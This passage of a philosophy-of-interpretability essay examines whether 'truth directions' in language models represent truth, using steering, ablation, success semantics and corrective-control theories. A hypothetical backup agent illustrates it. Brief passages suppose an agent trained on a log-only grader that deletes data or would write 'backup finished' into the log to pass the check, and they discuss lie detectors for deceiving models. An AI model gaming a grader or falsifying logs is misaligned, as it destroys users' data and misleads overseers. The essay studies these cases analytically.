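Whether J has a null space beyond the zero vector depends on which outputs we record. Qwen3-1.7B has activations of 2,048 numbers and scores about 152,000 tokens. If we record all the scores, J has about 152,000 rows and only 2,048 columns, so its null space usually contains no nonzero vectors, except in cases such as a normalisation step that removes an activation's length. Without nonzero vectors in the null space, the argument for exact equivalence fails, although some pushes may have effects too small to notice. If we record only the difference between the scores for "Yes" and "No", J has a single row and its null space has 2,047 dimensions. Very many vectors then have the same effect on that difference, but their effects on other scores may differ.

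Two vectors can score equally in an experiment because both control the behaviour or because neither does. If a steering vector does no better than leaving the model alone, a match with an orthogonal vector is unsurprising. Researchers have to compare both vectors with an unsteered model before concluding that the two are equivalent ways of controlling the behaviour.

In the refusal experiments, the vectors clearly have an effect. Kazei found directions by training a probe, by taking a feature from a dictionary of the model's features, and by searching directly for a direction that caused refusals. The directions were between 50 and 81 degrees apart, yet steering along any of them made most wrong answers begin like refusals. The orthogonal directions in the cones of Yu and colleagues also clearly have an effect.

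Finding several directions that each change a model's answers does not show that the model has several truth features. Suppose the later layers add up the activations along five orthogonal directions, and the model answers "Yes" when the total exceeds 9. A true statement has an activation of 2 along each direction, for a total of 10, and a false statement has a total of 8. Ablating any one direction from a true statement lowers the total to 8, so the model answers "No". Adding enough of any one direction to a false statement makes it answer "Yes". Researchers would find a five-dimensional cone of effective directions, although the model's answer depends only on the total.

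The strength of the push matters for the same reason. Any direction with a positive component along the direction the model reads will change the answer if we push hard enough. In 2,048 dimensions, a random direction typically has a component of about 1/√2048 of its length, positive or negative. If the sign is right, a push in the random direction would need to be roughly 45 times as strong to have the same effect, ignoring any damage from such a large push. A report that some direction "also works" is therefore hard to assess unless it gives the strength of the push.

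These results bear on which direction carries the content, not on what that content is. Five directions could all carry the same content, just as five thermometers can all measure the temperature of one room. Even a unique direction could stand for truth, endorsement or a readiness to agree. But non-uniqueness does weaken one argument for the truth reading. If very different vectors all produce "Yes", the fact that a particular vector does so is weak evidence that the model normally uses that vector to judge statements.

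### What ablation can show

Steering shows what a direction can make a model do. It might force an answer through a direction that the model never uses for that purpose, just as someone can move a clock's hands without touching the mechanism that normally drives them. Ablation shows what the model can no longer do without the direction, so it is the more relevant test of Harding's second condition, that the model uses the information.

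If a model can no longer tell true statements from false ones after an ablation, the removed component contained something the model needed in that test, but this need not have been a representation of truth. Removing a car's battery stops the radio, though the battery carries no information about the broadcast. Similarly, a direction might hold information the model needs to understand the question or to produce either answer. Testing the model on unrelated tasks helps rule out general damage, but those tasks should include other questions with "Yes" and "No" answers. Otherwise, a direction for agreeing would look specific to truth.

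If ablation removes a model's information about truth, the model's answers should become uncertain or no better than chance. If the model instead confidently calls every statement false, ablation has probably moved its activations to the "false" end of the direction. Yu and colleagues counted an ablation as successful when the answer to a true statement changed from "Yes" to "No", and they had trained their directions to produce that change. We therefore can't tell from their figures whether ablation removed the model's judgement or reversed it.

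If ablating a direction changes nothing, the model may still have been using it. For example, the model might store two copies of a judgement and answer "Yes" if either is active, so ablating one copy would not change its answer.

| Ablated | Copy A | Copy B | Answer to "Paris is in France" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | active | active | Yes |
| A | removed | active | Yes |
| B | active | removed | Yes |
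| Both | removed | removed | No |

Testing A and B separately would suggest that neither matters. According to Harding, back-up mechanisms in later layers may also hide the effect of an intervention. One remedy is to translate the activations after each layer into predicted words and look for an effect before later layers compensate for it.

Models seem to store much of this information more than once. When Ying and colleagues repeatedly removed the best general direction and trained a new probe, each of the first five mutually orthogonal directions classified statements well across all the kinds tested. Removing one direction therefore leaves plenty of information for later layers to read, although this doesn't show that the model uses all five. Galeone and colleagues found no change in behaviour when they ablated the 500 neurons in layer 15 that best distinguished invented things from real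 ones. The model may not have used those neurons to decide whether to refuse, or other parts of it may have carried the same information.

A null result after ablating one direction is inconclusive because other directions may still encode the property. Researchers can respond by removing one direction after another until no linear probe succeeds, but Harding points out that a non-linear probe may still recover the property, so the model's later layers might too. Each removal also makes it more likely that the intervention destroys something else, such as information about the subject of a sentence. If the model fails after twenty removals, that other damage may be the cause.

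Ablation could better separate truth from endorsement if researchers measured its effect on a model's answers to two questions, whether a statement is true and whether most people say it is. They could use statements, like those about the Great Wall and lightning, for which the model answers both questions correctly before ablation. Removing a truth feature should mainly harm answers to the first question, and removing an endorsement feature should mainly harm answers to the second. Both questions call for "Yes" or "No", so removing a feature for agreeing should affect them equally. If ablation mainly harmed answers to one question, researchers would still have to explain why redundancy had not protected them, but the loss would be much harder to attribute to general damage or to a change in how the model begins its answers.

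## Effects on action and truth as what makes action succeed

Most of the steering experiments measured what a model said. A model that works as an agent also runs commands, changes files and sends messages, and whether these actions succeed depends on more than text. If an internal state marks an incomplete backup as complete and the agent then deletes the only copy of a file, the file is gone whatever the agent had read. According to success semantics, a theory of content, a belief is true in the circumstances that would make the actions it causes succeed. The theory therefore explains a state's content by its effects rather than its causes.

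### From Ramsey's chicken to Whyte's schema

The idea comes from Frank Ramsey, who in 1927 described a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar. Avoiding them is useful if they are poisonous and wastes a meal if they are not, so Ramsey proposed that the chicken believes they are poisonous. According to Nanay's *Success semantics* (2012), Ramsey meant this account only for simple beliefs and explicitly excluded beliefs expressed in words.

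J. T. Whyte extended it to all beliefs in 1990. A belief causes an action only together with a desire, so let A(B, D) be the action that belief B would cause if combined with desire D. Whyte's schema is then:

B is true if and only if p, where p is the condition that guarantees, for every desire D, that A(B, D) fulfils D.

For example, someone who believes that a bucket contains water might drink from it, water a plant or put out a fire. The results differ, but all three actions need water in the bucket. Dokic and Engel (2004), in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*, stress that p is this constant condition, not the result of any particular action. They add that the schema covers actions the belief would cause as well as those it has caused, so being useful once does not make a false belief true.

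The schema applies only to full beliefs. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of rain may stay at home to avoid a wet picnic, and that decision can succeed whether or not it rains. Activation along a truth direction varies by degree, so to apply the schema we would have to ask what the model would do if the activation lay clearly at one end.

Success semantics gives a definite answer for the lightning statement. Suppose an agent's truth direction marks "Lightning can strike the same place twice" as false, so the agent advises walkers in a storm to go to a tree that lightning has just hit. This plan relies on lightning not striking there again, so the direction is mistaken even though it agrees with the proverb.

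### The backup that never finished

Suppose an agent has to free up space on a server without losing any data. The backup program's log contains the line "backup finished". An internal state, V, switches to +, and the agent deletes the old files. But a fault stopped the program from copying anything, and the backup disk is empty.

To find out what the deletion depends on, we can vary the log and the disk separately. V would not normally be + without the log entry, so in the last two rows we imagine that researchers set it to + by steering. The final column describes a grader that reads only the log.

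| Log entry? | Copy on disk? | Action with V at + | Data kept? | Passed by the grader? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | delete | yes | yes |
| yes | no | delete | no | yes |
| no | yes | delete | yes | no |
| no | no | delete | no | no |

Let L be 1 if the log entry exists and C be 1 if the copy exists. If success means keeping the data, then

S(L, C) = C.

Once we know whether the copy exists, the log entry makes no difference to success. On this measure, V stands for the actual backup and is mistaken in the second row. An asymmetric dependence theory would favour the log entry, because the disk can affect V only through the log. Success semantics also rules out the inverted interpretation here, because if + meant that the disk was empty, the agent would keep the data only when V was wrong.

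The log entry returns as a rival content if success means passing the grader, because then

S(L, C) = L.

V now stands for the log entry and is correct in the second row, even though the data are gone. The weights, the activations and the command that deletes the files could be identical in both cases. Training with this grader would also reward the agent for following the log, much as a rater who believes a myth rewards a model for repeating it.

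### Whose success counts

Whyte's schema mentions the agent's own desires, not those of its operator or grader. To apply it, we have to know what the agent wants, but several combinations of desire and belief explain the same deletion.

| What the agent wants | What V at + means | Why it deletes the files |
|---|---|---|
| To free up space and keep the data | the copy is on the disk | the data will survive |
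| To pass the grader's check | the log entry exists | the check will succeed |
| To destroy the data | the disk is empty | no copy will remain |

The last row combines the inverted interpretation with a goal inverted to match. Success semantics can therefore fail to rule out a permuted interpretation that changes desires along with beliefs. It rules out the inversion only if we have already determined what the goal is.

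One remedy is to use teleosemantics to determine what desires are for, and then use success to work out what beliefs mean. Dokic and Engel reject it because they think no account of desires can be independent of beliefs. Decision theorists infer both the beliefs and the desires of human beings from their choices. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that we can offer someone a choice between a dollar if P and a dollar if Q, and the choice shows which they think is more likely. A language model cannot receive the dollar, and we don't know that it would care about money if it could.

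An agent's behaviour in other situations can still narrow down its goals. An agent that wants to pass the check might write "backup finished" itself if it is allowed to edit the log, while one that wants to keep the data would have no reason to. An agent that wants to keep the data should stop if it sees a directory listing that shows an empty disk, while one that wants to destroy the data should go ahead. These tests assume that the listing has its ordinary meaning, so they again hold the periphery fixed. They also reveal goals only to the extent that the agent behaves consistently across situations.

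Developers could instead stipulate that an action succeeds when it achieves what the operator wants. V's content would then depend on someone else's purpose, as it does when functions come from use, and an agent trained on the grader's check may be using V for a different purpose.

### Actions that rest on many beliefs

One true belief rarely guarantees that an action succeeds. The agent might be right about the backup but delete the wrong folder. The usual reply, which Nanay compares to solving simultaneous equations, is to look at several actions that share one belief and differ in the rest. The agent might use V in deciding to delete old files, to restore a lost document or to tell a user that a laptop is safe to wipe. Each action succeeds only if certain other beliefs are also true, but all three succeed only if the backup exists, so V's content is that the backup exists.

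The log entry remains a rival despite this comparison. We could say that V means "the log entry exists" and that the agent also believes the log is accurate. If the entry exists and the log is accurate, then the copy exists and all three actions can succeed. We can restore textual endorsement as a rival in the same way, by adding a belief that what most text says is true.

To separate the readings, researchers could tell the agent that the backup program writes false log entries.

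| | If V means that the copy exists | If V means that the log entry exists |
|---|---|---|
| V after the warning | moves away from + | stays at + |
| The agent's action | does not delete | does not delete |

The agent behaves the same way on both readings, so we cannot tell from its actions alone which is correct. We might be able to tell from its activations, particularly if V stays at + while a separate state that tracks the log's reliability changes.

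Another objection, from Robert Brandom, is that an action can fail even if every belief behind it is true. In Nanay's example, someone correctly believes that the cookies are in the kitchen cupboard but doesn't know that the cupboard is locked. Whyte answered that people who act also believe that there are no obstacles. Nanay replies with a dilemma. If the extra belief is whatever people need to be motivated, they may need only not to think that there is an obstacle, or to think that they have a chance, and neither guarantees success. If the extra belief is defined as whatever would guarantee success, the theory becomes empty.

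Dokic and Engel treat most beliefs about obstacles as implicit, meaning that a successful agent would be justified in forming them. In *Still Unsuccessful*, González de Prado Salas (2018) replies that this account works only when the action succeeds. Someone who fails to drink from a flask because it has a hole can't infer from the failure that the flask had no hole, so there is no false implicit belief to explain the failure.

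Simon Blackburn's version of success semantics proposes that a word or other representation refers to a thing if, when actions based on the representation typically succeed, they do so partly because of something about that thing. Blackburn doesn't claim that truth guarantees success, so an unknown obstacle that makes an action fail is no objection to his account. The account also gives a plausible answer in the backup case, where the data survives a successful deletion because of the copy on the disk, not the log entry.

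González de Prado Salas argues that background conditions are still a problem for both versions. Cooking pasta in boiling water fails if the pasta is rotten, but rotten pasta doesn't stop the same water from calibrating a thermometer. Comparing the two actions therefore removes the state of the pasta from the content of "the water is boiling". But very low air pressure would make both actions fail, and an agent with a limited range of actions might never perform one that would remove air pressure from the content. Blackburn could include only the conditions that matter to an explanation, but which ones matter seems to depend on who is asking.

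In the backup example, every use of V might require the disk to remain readable for another week. The theory then can't easily determine whether V means "the copy exists" or "the copy exists and the disk will last". This gap is real but limited, because the extra condition makes V's content more demanding without replacing a fact about the disk with a fact about the log.

Nanay's own solution is to apply the theory only to states that immediately guide an action, such as a state that represents where a cup is as someone reaches for it. The restricted theory would fit a state that controls a robot's grip better than a direction that classifies sentences about Paris. A truth direction could at best qualify by contributing to such action-guiding states.

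Peter Godfrey-Smith raised a different worry, that a theory which defines content by success can no longer use content to explain success. If V's truth consists in what would make the agent keep the data, it sounds circular to say that the agent kept the data because V was true. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* defends such theories, arguing that attributions of content still provide good explanations. In the backup case, attributing content to V adds to the bare report of success, because it identifies the copy on the disk as the relevant fact and lets us predict how other actions based on V will turn out.

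### Standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein do not define content by success, but they agree that a belief must help guide action. They propose four requirements for a belief-like state in a language model, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the state should usually be right about matters on which we expect the model to have true beliefs.
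- Coherence: its verdicts should be consistent, extend to compound statements and stay the same when a statement is reworded.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading the state should work across subjects. A direction whose "true" end switched between geography and arithmetic would do badly.
- Use: the model should use the state, along with other information, in deciding what to produce.

Herrmann and Levinstein give two examples of what to look for when testing for use, though neither is an experimental result. In the first, a prompt describes someone leaving the house in the rain who can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model switches to the newspaper, this is evidence that the state was guiding its advice. In the second, they alter the activation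 for "75 is bigger than 50", and a model asked how to save money recommends the $75 record player because it is "cheaper".

These cases test more than a tendency to say "Yes", because changing a belief about umbrellas or numbers affects a different decision. They do not separate truth from textual endorsement, since the sentence about umbrellas is both true and widely endorsed. The advice to walkers in a storm would be a better test. If pushing the lightning statement towards "true" led the agent to send walkers away from the tree, and they were safer, the agent would be using the direction as a guide to lightning and not only to what people say about it.

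Testing whether a model uses a representation is harder for beliefs than for grammatical number, because a belief affects behaviour only together with a goal. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help both someone who wants to tell the truth and someone who wants to deceive, but lead them to say opposite things. A lie detector has to work when the model is deceiving as well as when it is being truthful, so a state that always pushed the model towards true answers would be the wrong one to read.

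Herrmann and Levinstein require a model's beliefs to be accurate rather than reasonable, partly because accuracy is easier to test and partly because true beliefs explain why a model performs well. But developers control what a model reads and could deceive it into holding false beliefs that were reasonable given its training. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that reasonableness may be the better standard for models trained on specially made text. The models with implanted falsehoods are examples of such models, and in *Believe It or Not* those falsehoods did guide behaviour.

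Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside the model partly because, in 2024, they thought language models did no long-term planning and had few ways to affect the world. That description is out of date for agents that edit code and run commands. These agents take many more actions, which we can use to infer what a state is for, although their goals may still be uncertain.

### Correspondences that a task exploits

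A state can also contribute to success as part of a larger structure. A map guides a walker because the distances between its marks correspond to distances on the ground. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams asks whether activations could represent the world in this way. For instance, activations for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves, with similar colours close together.

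Williams argues that correspondence alone does not give a structure content, because almost any structure corresponds to a great many others. Distances between states in a frog's brain might, by chance, match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. A correspondence gives a structure content only if the system exploits it, which requires two things. First, later processing must respond to the relations inside the structure. Second, the system's success at its tasks must depend on how well those relations match the relations outside it. The correspondence with the asteroids fails the second condition because the asteroids make no difference to whether the frog catches anything. Permuted interpretations that map the same states onto irrelevant objects fail it too.

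The first condition seems achievable. Williams describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick in which a model, asked for Poland's capital, added a particular vector to its activation and produced "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing China, its output tended towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so the mechanism is more complicated than this, but the model appears to use a relation between activations.

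The second condition is harder for a system that only reads and writes text, because its tasks may not involve the world. Suppose that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people hear about it and most still write "Warsaw". A model that wasn't trained on news of the move and answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict the next word. Williams uses training history to decide which task the model has, so the verdict can differ between a pretrained model and one fine-tuned with human feedback.

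A pretrained model might still represent real capitals. To imitate a writer who is bad at geography, it might first represent the actual capital and then shift its prediction away from it. Williams therefore concludes that working only with text is no barrier in principle. The proposed test is to adjust the model's activations to match either the real relation between countries and capitals or the pattern of which names occur together, and see which change improves performance more. The two patterns may differ for Australia, for example, whose name may occur more often with Sydney than with Canberra.

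An experiment by Chen and colleagues did part of this. They moved activations for city names further from the positions that matched the cities' real coordinates, and the models became worse at naming the right country. But they did not compare this with changes to word statistics. Williams adds that the experiment scored pretrained models on factual accuracy, when the standard of success for those models was predicting probable text.

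Researchers could run the same experiment on a truth direction by moving the activations of many disputed statements along it to match either the facts or the view found in most text, then measuring how well an agent performs. The result would depend strongly on the task. Keeping walkers safe would favour matching the facts about lightning, while guessing a crowd's quiz answers would favour matching the proverb. If performance on both tasks improved only when the activations matched the facts, the agent would have to be starting from the truth and working out the crowd's mistake. That would be strong evidence that the direction does not represent textual endorsement.

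### Having content and being corrected

A state can be about something that has no way to correct it. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, gives the example "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A laboratory might produce this sentence with a calibrated instrument, or a language model might produce it because such numbers are common in reports. The sentence has the same truth conditions either way, but a different amount of lead would change the number only in the laboratory's case.

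Reynolds distinguishes two ways facts can constrain a system's output. The constraint is derivative if people corrected their claims against the facts and the effects of those corrections survived in the training text. It is live if a new discrepancy can still reach the system and change its output. The system here includes everything that produces the output: the language model and any tools, records and human reviewers.

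The arrangement needs more than a live connection to correct its errors. Reynolds lists five further features, and the backup agent could have all of them.

| Feature | In the backup example |
|---|---|
| Access to the target | the agent can read the contents of the disk |
| Detectability | it can compare them with the original files |
| Independent checking | the comparison does not rely on the program that wrote the log |
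| Attribution | the comparison shows which files are missing |
| Effective uptake | the agent can postpone the deletion |

If any of these is entirely absent, the arrangement cannot correct the mistake in this way. An agent that lists the missing files but deletes the originals anyway is like Reynolds's thermometer, which has a working drift alarm that everyone ignores.

Independence matters even when two checks are equally accurate overall. Suppose a log wrongly lists 20 of 1,000 backups as successful. One check reads a status file written by the same program as the log, and another examines the disk. Each is wrong 20 times, so both are 98% accurate. If 18 of the first check's errors fall on the 20 wrongly logged backups, it catches only two of them. If only one of the second check's errors does, it catches 19 but also raises 19 false alarms. Reynolds proposes comparing checks by how often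 they repeat the original error and how often they interfere when nothing is wrong.

### What tools change

Whether a tool changes what V refers to depends on the theory of content. Suppose developers let the agent inspect the disk, and V now responds to what the agent finds there instead of to the log. If the goal is to keep the data, deleting the files safely still requires a copy, so on success semantics V means what it meant before and is correct more often. On a covariation theory, V's content might change from the log entry to the copy, because V now varies with the disk itself. Teleosemantics would allow a change only after training or another selection process had favoured the new connection.

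Reynolds's distinction fits the first of these answers best, since correction can improve without changing truth conditions. It also explains why different tools should help with different statements. Retrieval gives a model access to records, so it can help with the Great Wall myth if it finds a page that corrects it, but not if it finds one that repeats it. Running code can check a calculation, and a sensor can measure today's temperature, which no older document contains. Reynolds predicts that each tool will mainly improve the tasks that need what it supplies, and would count equal gains on all tasks as evidence against the account.

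Tool use adds other candidates for what V stands for. A program can pass every test and still be wrong, so a state that seems to mean "the program works" might mean "the tests pass". A disk listing also reaches a language model as text, so V might stand for whatever the latest tool output reports. A faulty listing would affect V in the same way whether V stands for tool output or for truth. As with text, sources that fail in different ways would help to separate the two readings.

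The system as a whole can behave better without involving V. Reynolds describes a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic that sends each proposed action through a separate classifier, which blocks any it classifies as destructive. Such a classifier could stop the deletion while V remained at +, leaving the agent's internal state as wrong as before.

To find out what happens inside the agent, researchers could track a truth direction during the backup task. They would first find the direction using ordinary statements, then vary the log and the disk independently and record the activation for "the backup finished" before and after the agent inspects the disk. They would then steer the activation towards "true". If the direction stands for truth and the agent uses it, this should make the agent both delete the old files and skip a second backup. If the direction merely made the agent more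 likely to act, the agent would delete the files but would not skip the second backup.

Researchers could then repeat the test on two copies of the agent, one trained with a grader that checks the disk and the other with a grader that checks only the log. If the direction tracked the disk in the first copy and the log in the second, the grader's criterion for success would have shaped what the direction tracks. If it tracked the disk in both, and the second copy deleted the files anyway, the log-only grader would have changed the agent's goal but not its representation of the backup.
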